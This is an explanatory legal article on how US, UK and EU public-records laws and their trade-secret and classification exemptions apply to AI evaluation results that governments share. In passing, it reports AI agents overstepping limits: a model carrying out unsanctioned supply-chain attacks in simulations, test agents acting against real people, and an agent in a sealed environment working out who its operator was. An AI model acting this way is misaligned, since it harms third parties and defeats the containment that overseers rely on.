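# Freedom-of-information laws, trade-secret exemptions and leak risk in sharing AI evaluation results

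## What an AI evaluation file contains and how public-records laws reach it

Public-records laws, which many countries call freedom-of-information or access-to-documents laws, give the public a right to obtain documents that public bodies hold. Legislatures passed the best-known ones before any public body tested advanced artificial intelligence. Several governments now test AI models, sometimes before the developer releases them, and each test produces an evaluation result that includes scores, transcripts, descriptions of weaknesses and a written assessment. Some governments share these results with partner governments, whose copies fall under their own public-records laws. A result that stays secret in one country might therefore have to be released in another.

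If the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a model and gives its findings to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a journalist in London or a competitor of the company that built the model might ask the British government for them. Whether a request succeeds depends on what the file contains, who made each part of it and which government receives the request.

### The testing bodies and the Network

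CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department. According to NIST, it was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, so a CAISI result can pass through several agencies before anyone sends it abroad.

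AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a request for its records goes to the department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It also cites a Politico report that the White House asked the leading developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Because AISI depends on developers' cooperation, it has reason to worry about how they would react to a forced release of its records.

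The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, relies less on voluntary cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office is also building up its own testing and has appointed a lead scientific adviser whose work includes model evaluation, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

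These bodies meet in a group that governments formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here, the Network). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK became the Network's coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network has no public-records law of its own, so someone who wants a document has to request it from a member under that member's law.

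### Why a result can be sensitive

Some of the harm is commercial, because a government score ranks one company's product against another's with more authority than a company's own marketing. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest freely downloadable model at such work. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Buyers of AI services and competitors' sales teams could use those figures.

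Disclosure can also create a security risk, because a detailed account of how testers got past a model's defences can help someone else do the same. Even the Canadian institute's case for maximum transparency, as AISI summarises it, allows for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous chemical, biological or cyber datasets and the details of techniques for defeating safeguards. This is partly to prevent misuse and partly to avoid contamination, since a published test loses its value once developers' training data includes it.

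An evaluation file can also contain findings that embarrass the developer or the tester. The AISI index of publications includes a September 2026 finding that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also includes an incident report on AISI itself, after AI agents in a routine test took sustained action against real people and organisations. None of the three main laws in this area exempts information just because it is embarrassing, so a company that fears embarrassment will usually have to argue commercial harm instead.

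### The specimen file

Comparing countries is easier with one set of facts. The file below is an invention, though its parts resemble what testing bodies really produce. A company gives an unreleased model to an institute. The institute tests it and sends its findings to a partner institute in another country. The resulting specimen file has five items:

- Item A: documents that the developer supplied, such as a technical description of the model and the company's own test results.
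- Item B: the scores and the written report that the institute produced by its own tests.
- Item C: transcripts and logs that name testers or people who took part in a study.
- Item D: descriptions, in general terms, of safety weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed.
- Item E: correspondence with the partner institute, including the partner's copy of item B.

The distinction between A and B matters most. A developer may regard both as its secrets, but it is the submitter (the company or government that gave the information to the body now holding it) only for A. B is a result the government generated, and an exemption that protects what a company handed over may not cover what a public body found out for itself. The distinction is less clear in practice because a report in B will often quote or paraphrase A. The Kimi K3 assessment is a real example of B, but two institutes in two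 countries produced it together, so neither simply received it from the other.

Item C can contain unintended personal details. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent in a sealed test environment on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name and inferred who its human operator was. A log of that run would need careful reading before release, even if the testers had never typed a name into it.

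Item D becomes less sensitive sooner than the other items, because a weakness that the developer has repaired is much less useful to an attacker than one that still works. The date of a request can therefore matter as much as its wording.

### What happens to a request

The three main laws are the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 (the UK Act) and Regulation 1049/2001, which governs documents of the European Parliament, Council and Commission. They differ considerably in what they protect, but officials follow similar steps when handling a request under each.

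A public-records law reaches an evaluation file only if it covers the body holding the file. FOIA covers federal agencies, including CAISI's parent, and Regulation 1049/2001 covers the Commission and therefore the AI Office. In Britain, DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) responds to a September 2024 request about an invitation-only conference that AISI was planning in San Francisco. The requester wanted the budget, the guest list and an explanation of how the organisers chose the guests. The department answered under the UK Act within a week and released part of this information. The request did not concern test results, but the department evidently accepted that the Act reaches AISI's records. None of the three laws covers private developers, so nobody can use them to obtain item A unless the developer has given a copy to a public body.

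The next question is whether the body holds the record. Under section 3 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, an authority holds information if it has it "otherwise than on behalf of another person", or if someone else has it on the authority's behalf. US courts ask whether the agency created or obtained the record and controlled it when the request came in. Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents that an institution drew up or received and still possesses. None of these tests requires the body to have written the document. Under the British wording, AISI could argue that it merely stores a US report on CAISI's behalf. That argument might work for a sealed backup, but it looks weak for a report that AISI's staff read and use in their own work.

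The UK Act applies to the information that the authority holds when the request arrives, and the authority can take a later deletion into account only if it would have happened without the request. Returning the partner's report after a journalist has asked for it therefore does not put the report out of the Act's reach, but deleting it on a schedule that the institute fixed in advance might. The Act also gives the requester a separate right to know whether the authority holds the information, unless an exemption removes that right too. If the authority confirms that it holds an evaluation of an unannounced model, it could reveal that the model exists.

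If the body holds the record, the official looks for an exemption, which is a ground for withholding information (EU law calls it an "exception"). The official must withhold information covered by a mandatory exemption but can release information covered by an optional one, even if the submitter objects.

Some exemptions also require a public interest test, which weighs the benefit of disclosure against the harm. Section 2 of the UK Act lists "absolute" exemptions, which need no weighing, including the one for information received in confidence. For every other exemption, the authority may withhold information only if the public interest in keeping the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so an even balance favours the requester. An absolute exemption removes the duty to disclose but does not itself forbid disclosure. Whether the authority may still disclose depends on other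 law, such as a duty of confidence owed to the submitter.

An exemption can cover part of a file and leave the rest open to disclosure. The UK Act removes the duty to disclose only "to the extent that" an exemption applies, and the US and EU laws also provide for partial release. An institute could redact the names in item C and all of item D, and still have to release much of item B.

The last step is review. In the US, a dissatisfied requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. In the EU, the requester can ask the Commission to reconsider, then turn to the European Ombudsman or the General Court. In the UK, the requester can seek an internal review by the department, then complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Section 57 of the UK Act gives the right to appeal to the tribunal to the requester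 and the public authority, but does not mention the company or foreign government whose information is at stake. Review is probably the most uncomfortable step for anyone sharing a file, because officials can sincerely promise a partner that they will resist disclosure, but a reviewer outside their institute may overrule them.

### Why the holder's law governs the copy

A public-records law places duties only on its own country's public bodies and covers the information they hold. In *Maurizi & Ors v The Information Commissioner & Ors* (2021), the First-tier Tribunal noted that every authority on the UK Act's list is in the United Kingdom, so the Act's obligations fall only on people there. No one can use the Act to make CAISI release anything. Likewise, a US decision to withhold item B applies only to the American copy. DSIT holds the British copy and needs a ground in British law to refuse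 to release it.

The sender's wishes can count only where the holder's law gives them weight, for instance by protecting confidences or relations with other states. Two officials could each apply their own law correctly to identical copies of B and reach opposite decisions. Onward sharing (passing a result received from one government or developer to another recipient) adds another law each time.

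### Who may ask

The journalist in London can use the UK Act, and so can almost anyone else. Appeals by several people, including the Italian journalist Maurizi, raised the question of whether the Act's right to information for "any person" covers someone abroad. In a leading textbook, the barrister Philip Coppel had doubted that it did, because Parliament is presumed to legislate for people within its own territory. The First-tier Tribunal found that presumption weak here. The Act imposes no duty on anyone abroad, and requesters must give a name and an address for correspondence, which can be an email address, but do not have to state their nationality or residence. 5 Essex Chambers' *The rights under s1(1) and s50(1) FOIA may be exercised* (2021) reports that the right extends to an individual outside the UK with no obvious connection to the country.

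The ruling has limited authority because all the parties agreed on the outcome, although counsel did explore the opposing arguments, and because the tribunal's decisions do not bind later ones. This matters little in practice because, as Coppel himself concedes, a foreign applicant can always have an undisclosed local agent send the request.

Competitors can also make requests under the Act. The Information Commissioner's Office, in *Consideration of the applicant’s identity or motives*, tells authorities to consider whether information is suitable for release to "anyone and everyone", and quotes an earlier tribunal that called the Act "applicant and motive blind". *The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, offers practical ways to use the Act to business advantage. A rival developer doesn't need to file its own request, because anything DSIT releases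 to the journalist is in effect available to the rival too.

FOIA also gives the right of access to "any person", including foreign citizens and companies, although US intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments or their representatives. Regulation 1049/2001 guarantees the right only to EU citizens and to people and companies resident or registered in a member state. It lets the institutions extend the right to others, however, and the Commission did so in its own rules in 2001. The London journalist could therefore send the same request to authorities in Washington, London and Brussels.

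### Release, publication and leaks

A test result can become public in three ways. The first is compelled release, in which someone requests the result under a public-records law and the holder, or a reviewer above it, concludes that the law requires disclosure. This can happen even if the government wanted to keep the document secret.

The government decides whether to publish its evaluation results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits CAISI with a leading role in publicising how Chinese models compare with American ones. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The joint Kimi K3 assessment still appeared on NIST's website the next month. Such an order can stop publication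 without changing what FOIA requires, because the reports still exist and an agency still holds them. Published reports are also usually incomplete. The Kimi K3 report gives scores and methods but no complete set of transcripts, and a requester could still ask for any logs the two institutes kept.

An unauthorised leak happens when someone with access passes a document on without permission, or an intruder takes it. Items C and D may come out whole because no official has first applied exemptions or blacked out names. Public-records law neither authorises nor prevents leaks. Sharing also raises this risk, whatever the law in the receiving country, because it puts the file in front of more people and on more computer systems.

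## The US exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information

A developer whose evaluation file is held by a US federal agency will look first to the fourth of FOIA's nine exemptions. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". Trade secrets don't have to meet any further conditions. Other business information qualifies only if it is commercial or financial, comes from someone outside the federal government, and is privileged or confidential. If the requester sues, the agency has to prove that each of these conditions is met.

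The statute defines few of its terms, so the detail comes from the federal appeals courts, called circuits. A circuit's rulings bind only the trial courts in its region, and the circuits disagree on some points that matter for AI testing. Requesters have some choice of circuit because they can sue where they live or do business, where the records are, or in the District of Columbia. The journalist in London could sue in Washington, while a newspaper in New York or San Francisco could choose between its home circuit and the D.C. Circuit, depending on which had more favorable case law.

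### Trade secrets

Under FOIA, little of a developer's file counts as a trade secret, though the developer might well call all of it one. Courts once applied the term to almost any information that gave a business an advantage over its competitors. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit replaced this with a much narrower definition: a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a business uses in making its goods, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. A trade secret must also relate directly to the production process. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the Tenth Circuit adopted the same definition in 1990, because the broader one would have made the rest of the exemption redundant.

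Courts have accepted blueprints, manufacturing designs and drug formulas as trade secrets, but have rejected descriptions of how a finished product performs. In a 2001 case, the D.C. Circuit held that an airbag's features and performance fall outside the definition of a trade secret because they concern only the end product. The part of item A that explains how the developer trained its model could qualify as a trade secret. A test score looks much more like the airbag data, even if the developer ran the test itself.

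### Commercial information

In the 1983 case, the D.C. Circuit also held that a record is commercial if the submitter has a "commercial interest" in it. A company can claim such an interest in nearly anything it would prefer to hide, but recent rulings have been stricter. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. DOJ* (2023), the D.C. Circuit required information to be commercial "in and of itself", meaning that it serves a commercial function or has a commercial nature. The court held that the agency, which had withheld contractors' names, had not explained in enough detail why the names were commercial, and that bad consequences for a business were not enough to make them so.

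The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). A nonprofit newsroom had asked for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by type of job, sex and race. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors. It argued that a headcount shows how much a contractor can sell, and gave the example of Allied Universal, a security company that sells hours of its guards' time. The judges answered that those sales also depend on wages, schedules and overheads, none of which appeared in the reports. They held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The reports met neither condition, so the department had to release them.

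Test results a developer hands over should qualify as commercial information more easily than headcounts, because they describe the product. The Ninth Circuit's list of commercial information includes records of the health and safety experience of a company's products, which are close to what an AI developer's safety tests produce. The list also covers forecasts of future business, so it probably doesn't matter if the model is unreleased.

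The exemption is less likely to protect information about how a company runs itself. In 2021 a federal court in New York refused to treat information about the design of VW's compliance programme as commercial, because the agency had not shown that it was closely connected to sales, profits or similar matters. In 2013 a Washington trial court held that possible damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. A finding that a model attacked other people's software in a simulation might still count as commercial because it describes the product.

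### From competitive harm to privacy

For 45 years, the hardest part of applying Exemption 4 was deciding what counted as "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit treated information as confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. Some courts later added a third ground, harm to the effectiveness of a government programme. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a dispute over safety reports that a nuclear industry body had given to the regulator, the D.C. Circuit limited the 1974 test to information that the government had required. Volunteered information was confidential if the submitter customarily kept it from the public.

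Since CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, a developer would have had a fairly easy time in Washington even under the older law.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made it easier for submitters nationwide to keep their information from being disclosed. A newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery shop took in from food stamps, the federal benefit for buying food. The Eighth Circuit had sided with the newspaper, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Gorsuch's opinion read "confidential" as dictionaries defined it when Congress passed FOIA, as private or secret, and found no competitive-harm requirement in those definitions. The Court held that information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually treats it as private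 and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Willamette Law Online's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) records that six justices supported the opinion and that Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, dissented in part. Breyer objected that a tool for examining relations between government and business should not be "unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". AI testing illustrates his concern well, because the developer and the testing body will often both want secrecy. However, the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) raised the possibility that wider protection would make some companies more willing to give the government information, and voluntary testing depends on that willingness.

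The Court's use of "at least" left open whether information must be submitted under an assurance of privacy to count as confidential. The Court did not have to decide this because the Department of Agriculture's regulations had promised the food-stamp retailers privacy. Guidance issued by the Department of Justice in October 2019 advises agencies, as sound practice, to consider whether the circumstances in which they received the information imply an assurance, which need not be in writing. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019) read the guidance as confirming that no assurance is currently required. The federal trial court in Washington treats a missing assurance as one factor among several, while some other courts have assumed, without deciding, that the submitter needs one.

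Courts agree more about cases in which the agency told the submitter that it would publish the information, and several have held that such information is not confidential. A promise of confidentiality in a testing agreement would give the developer everything the Supreme Court asked for. A clause reserving the agency's right to publish would weaken any later claim that the material it covered was private.

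The agency must also prove that the owner actually keeps the information private. Judges look for restricted access, confidentiality markings and non-disclosure agreements, and expect sworn statements with specific facts. In 2022 a Washington trial court refused to accept an agency's general impression of how an industry viewed its information. A developer that publishes a score in its launch announcement can't later claim that the score is confidential.

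Sharing a document with a limited group does not by itself end its confidentiality. In the D.C. Circuit's *Gulf & Western Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1979), the weapons maker Norris had let a competitor's lawyer read a file but refused to let him copy the sensitive documents. The court held that Norris's information would lose its protection only if it had been publicly disseminated and was available from another source. By the same reasoning, CAISI should be able to give item A to AISI under a duty of confidence without weakening its position in an American court, but only as long as the British copy stays out of the public domain.

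### The harm an agency must foresee

By the time of the food-stamp case, Congress had already added another requirement for withholding information. Under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release.

In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so the agency has to show foreseeable harm to those interests. This requirement brings back part of what the Supreme Court removed in 2019, as a Washington trial judge conceded that same year. A judge in northern California took a view more favourable to secrecy, holding that the loss of privacy is itself the harm and the agency need not show any other.

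The government has lost cases because of this rule. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Center for Investigative Reporting v. US Department of Labor* (2019), a court in northern California ordered the release of an earlier batch of contractors' workforce reports because the government "failed to carry its burden" on foreseeable harm. In 2022 a Washington trial court accepted in principle that release might hurt some companies' competitive position, but found the Federal Communications Commission's account of the harm too vague.

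Under the Second Circuit's reading of Exemption 4 in *Seife*, danger to the public does not count as a reason to withhold AI evaluation results. Suppose a log in an evaluation file would help someone get a model to assist with a cyberattack. That danger might be the best reason to withhold the log, but the agency would have to explain how release would hurt the developer's business, or use one of the security grounds outside Exemption 4.

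### Results that the government generates itself

The phrase "obtained from a person" is the exemption's main weakness for AI testing. Courts have held that this phrase excludes information the federal government generated itself, which makes up most of a CAISI evaluation.

The leading case is the Second Circuit's *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010). In 2008 Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve Board which banks had borrowed from its emergency lending programmes, how much, and against what collateral. The Board argued that this information came from the banks, because the Reserve Banks approved their loan requests more or less automatically. The court disagreed, reasoning that a loan did not exist until a Reserve Bank approved it, so the record of the loan described the Reserve Bank's own action. The borrower had not supplied that record, even if a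 reader could infer facts about the borrower from it.

The Board also warned that disclosure would scare banks away from emergency loans and might set off bank runs. The judges called such arguments plausible but told the Board to take them to Congress. CAISI could expect a similar answer, at least in New York, if it argued that releasing test results would drive developers out of voluntary testing. After the ruling, an association of banks asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2010).

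The facts of an older case, *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), are closer to AI testing. The Veterans Administration (VA) tested hearing aids to decide which ones to buy, and the publisher of a consumer magazine wanted the results. A judge in the Southern District of New York held that the test records were not exempt. The agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside. Government staff had done the testing with their own expertise and equipment, so the data did not come from the manufacturers.

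The programme worked much as AI testing does. In one round, described in a report in NIST's archive, a VA laboratory weighted the raw data on 123 hearing aid models and turned it into a single performance score for each. If the hearing aids were AI models, the judge's reasoning would cover most of item B.

The case has limited weight as precedent, though, because it is one trial court's decision and the appeal ended without a ruling after the dispute became moot. Circuit Judge Anderson noted on appeal that the trial judge had refused to order the release of the comparative scores and scoring schemes the publisher wanted. The trial judge had claimed discretion to withhold records even where no exemption applied. Several appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit, have since rejected that discretion. A requester today would cite the trial judge's reasoning on Exemption 4 and argue that his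 refusal to release the scores is out of date.

Some precedents favor developers. In *Gulf & Western*, a government audit report on Norris contained its costs, scrap rates and break-even point. Although government auditors had written the report, the D.C. Circuit let the Defense Department delete every passage that contained Norris's figures or from which a reader could work them out, because competitors could otherwise have calculated Norris's future bids and undercut them. Other courts have extended this reasoning to a ratio that an agency calculated from employers' numbers, and to government research on a mine, which the judge did not consider independent because it relied so heavily on the company's data.

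The most useful precedent for a developer is probably *Lion Raisins v. USDA* (2004). The Ninth Circuit held that information from government inspections of raisins was "obtained from a person", including inspectors' observations of the raisins' weight, colour, size and sugar content during visits to the plant. On that view, measuring a company's product counts as obtaining information from the company, and the same could be true of measuring its model.

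The raisin and hearing-aid decisions are hard to reconcile. A requester could point out that anyone at the plant with a scale and a colour chart would have recorded much the same things about the raisins, whereas a model's score for writing working cyberattacks depends on tasks the government designed and on how it chose to run and mark them. The developer could answer that the tasks only reveal capabilities the model already had, and that nobody outside the company could have tested them without its permission. The Second Circuit distinguished *Gulf & Western* by contrasting company data that the government had "slightly reprocessed" with a record of the government's own executive actions, but an AI evaluation fits neither description. Outside the Ninth Circuit, the requester seems to have the better argument, but the question is not settled.

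### Results that come from a foreign government

If the UK's AISI tests a model and sends its findings to CAISI, whether the US exemption covers them depends on whether a foreign government counts as a "person" under US freedom-of-information law.

Exemption 4 can cover information from a foreign government agency, the Fifth Circuit held in *Stone v. Export-Import Bank of the United States* (1977). Richard Stone had requested a $180 million loan agreement between the Export-Import Bank, a US federal bank, and the Bank for Foreign Trade, an agency of the Soviet Union. He argued that Congress had meant the exemption to protect only Americans. The court ruled that the Soviet bank was a "person" because the term includes any public or private organisation other than an "agency", which is defined as an authority of the US government. A Washington trial court followed the ruling in *Comstock Intern.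 v. Export-Import Bank of US*, and the Department of Justice's guide lists foreign agencies among the persons whom the exemption covers.

If CAISI tests a model, its report may fall outside Exemption 4 because the government generated it. But if AISI runs the same tests and sends its report to CAISI, that report meets this part of the exemption because CAISI obtained it from a person.

The rest of the exemption is harder for a British report to satisfy. Stone had conceded that the loan agreement was commercial or financial, so the Fifth Circuit did not examine this. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2002), the D.C. Circuit considered records of owl sightings that federal and state agencies had agreed to collect. It was not persuaded that the records were commercial, because government had created the data and nothing showed that the suppliers had a commercial interest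 in keeping it secret. A requester could argue the same about AISI's report. CAISI could reply that an evaluation, unlike the owl records, describes a commercial product, and that Exemption 4 can protect the business of someone other than the supplier. The D.C. Circuit accepted the second argument in 1980.

The foreseeable-harm requirement is harder to meet. *Seife* refers to harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. When AISI is the submitter, it has no significant interests of that kind, and the developer that would be harmed submitted nothing to CAISI. A court might read the developer's interests into the rule, as courts have done with the exemption itself, but that would extend *Seife*. Damage to relations with the UK is a diplomatic harm, which Exemption 4 does not obviously cover.

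### Notice, the Trade Secrets Act and suits to block release

Executive Order 12,600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, requires agencies to notify a submitter before releasing its confidential commercial information and to let it object, so developers do not have to rely on the agency to defend them. The order's definition of a submitter includes foreign governments, so AISI could also receive notice about material it had sent.

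According to the Ninth Circuit, the Labor Department notified the contractors, gave them a chance to object, and released the workforce reports of all those that did not. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *Department Of Justice Issues New Guidance On Exemption 4* (2019), advises companies to explain in their objections how they kept the information private and what assurances the agency gave them. Since the order concerns information that a submitter provided, CAISI might decide that it does not have to give notice before releasing its own findings. A developer could address this by writing a right to notice into its testing agreement.

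Notice does little to protect a company if the agency can release the information anyway, and FOIA by itself allows that. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop the government from disclosing information about the company. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit agencies to withhold information but do not require them to. The statute therefore protects submitters only to the extent that the agency itself wants confidentiality.

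The Trade Secrets Act can require agencies to withhold information that Exemption 4 only allows them to withhold. The act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose many kinds of business information, including a company's processes, operations and profits, unless the law authorises them to. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the act covers at least everything within Exemption 4, so in that circuit an agency must withhold exempt information unless another law authorises its release. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision made this less certain by widening Exemption 4, possibly beyond the reach of the act. The Ninth Circuit left the question open in 2022.

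The act does not protect information outside Exemption 4, because FOIA then authorises the release. Its wording also covers disclosures that never become public, so CAISI would be wise to have the developer's consent, or some other legal authority, before giving item A to a foreign partner.

A company can enforce these limits by suing the agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal decisions, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. These suits have deadlines, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by the software company Synopsys in a dispute over workforce reports because the company had filed it too late, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Evans v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2021).

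### The specimen file under Exemption 4

Suppose first that CAISI tested the model and the request is for CAISI's copy of the file. Item A is then the part best protected from disclosure, and the law on it is mostly settled. The technical description may contain trade secrets. The company's test results describe its product and came from a person outside government, and they are confidential if the company has kept them private. CAISI would still have to show foreseeable harm, which gets harder with time because a rival can learn much less from a description of a model two generations old than from one of next month's model.

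The only reasonably firm point about item B is that CAISI can delete passages that quote item A or would let a reader reconstruct it. It would have to do so passage by passage, because courts don't accept that a whole document came from a company just because part of it did. Whether the exemption covers the scores and CAISI's own analysis has to be inferred from cases about loans, hearing aids and raisins. On that question, a requester would probably win in New York, and the developer has a real chance in California. A foreign requester is most likely to sue in Washington, D.C., where the D.C. Circuit's older rulings exclude information generated within the government from the exemption but protect what a submitter supplied. The outcome there may depend on how much the report reveals about how the company built the model.

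Government testers wrote the prompts in the item C transcripts, so the exemption does not cover them. The model wrote the replies, and the argument about raisins and hearing aids applies to them as well. Only FOIA's separate exemptions for personal privacy could protect the names of testers and study participants. The Ninth Circuit cited an earlier ruling that the names and home addresses of a company's employees are not commercial, and a federal tester's name has even less to do with commerce.

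Whether item D is protected depends on who found the weakness. If the developer reported it to CAISI, it has the same protection as item A. If CAISI found it, its protection is as uncertain as item B's. In both cases, at least until the company fixes the flaw, it can plausibly argue that disclosure would make customers hesitate to buy the model, which is the kind of harm *Seife* requires. Exemption 4 is poorly suited to the separate concern that someone might exploit the flaw.

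In item E, only the letters from AISI, not those from CAISI, came from a "person" in the exemption's sense. Sending a copy of item B to London would not change the status of the copy CAISI kept, because CAISI generated it. Much of the correspondence in item E will be about meetings and test schedules, which are hard to describe as commercial. The developer's name could be an exception. In 2015 a Washington trial court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme, even where the names appeared only in officials' internal emails. After the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling, CAISI would have to explain why the name is itself commercial information. It might be able to do so if the name would reveal an unannounced model.

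If AISI did the testing and CAISI only received the report, item B meets the "person" requirement, and *Stone* makes that conclusion fairly secure. We can only infer whether the report is commercial and whose harm counts.

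## Classification and other US grounds for withholding test results

Exemption 4 may not cover government testers' own findings about an AI system, and it does not let an agency withhold information on the ground that releasing it would endanger the public. Three other FOIA exemptions can partly fill these gaps. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers some of the government's internal papers.

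### Classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that an official has properly classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. President Obama set the rules in Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009. The official must place the information in one of the order's categories and be able to describe how its unauthorised disclosure could damage national security. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to it, and weapons of mass destruction. A result showing that a model can break into networks or help someone build a biological weapon could fit, whoever produced it, but a score for summarising legal documents almost certainly could not.

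The order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so they can't classify a poor score just to protect the developer's sales. Requesters have difficulty enforcing that limit because judges usually defer to an agency's sworn prediction of harm from disclosure. An agency can also classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision and considers the document individually.

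One category, "foreign government information", matters particularly for shared results. It covers information that a foreign government supplied expecting the United States to keep it, or its source, in confidence. It also covers information that the US government produced under a joint arrangement with a foreign government, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information damages national security. So if AISI sends CAISI a report in confidence, CAISI doesn't have to show that the scores themselves are dangerous or that anyone would lose money.

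The part about joint arrangements could extend this protection to American work. NIST announced in September 2025 that CAISI had worked with AISI to examine OpenAI and Anthropic systems for security flaws. Results from a project like that could count as foreign government information even if CAISI's staff wrote them entirely, as long as the two governments had agreed on secrecy. Exemption 1 would still protect the results only after an official classified them, and the same is true of a confidential email from London in a CAISI inbox.

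In *Center for International Environmental Law v. Office of the United States Trade Representative* (2013), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold its own paper, which it had shown to other countries. The paper gave a US interpretation of a phrase in a proposed trade agreement. The trial judge had ordered its release, but the appeals court reversed, deferring to the trade office's prediction that disclosure would reduce its flexibility in later negotiations. CAISI could cite the case to withhold a copy of item B that it had sent to London, although test scores for a commercial product resemble diplomacy much less than a negotiating position does.

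### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, giving several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models have reached it. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

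The order classifies the process and does not state that every score is secret, though in practice many will be. Anyone who writes a document from classified material has to carry the classification over to any part that would reveal that material, and a detailed report of a model's results on a secret test against a secret threshold would reveal a good deal about both. If the NSA's process produced the cyber part of item B, Exemption 1 would probably cover most of it.

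The order does not change the status of results from outside that process. It mentions only cyber capabilities, so it does not classify tests of biological knowledge or deception, and it does not require CAISI to classify its own cyber tests. CAISI can choose to do more of its work in classified environments, since the agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 support testing there.

The confidentiality requirements in the order apply to government access to covered models, but the order doesn't specify what confidentiality applies to the results. It provides for access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the models to other trusted partners, subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property. It lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", without mentioning foreign governments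 or FOIA.

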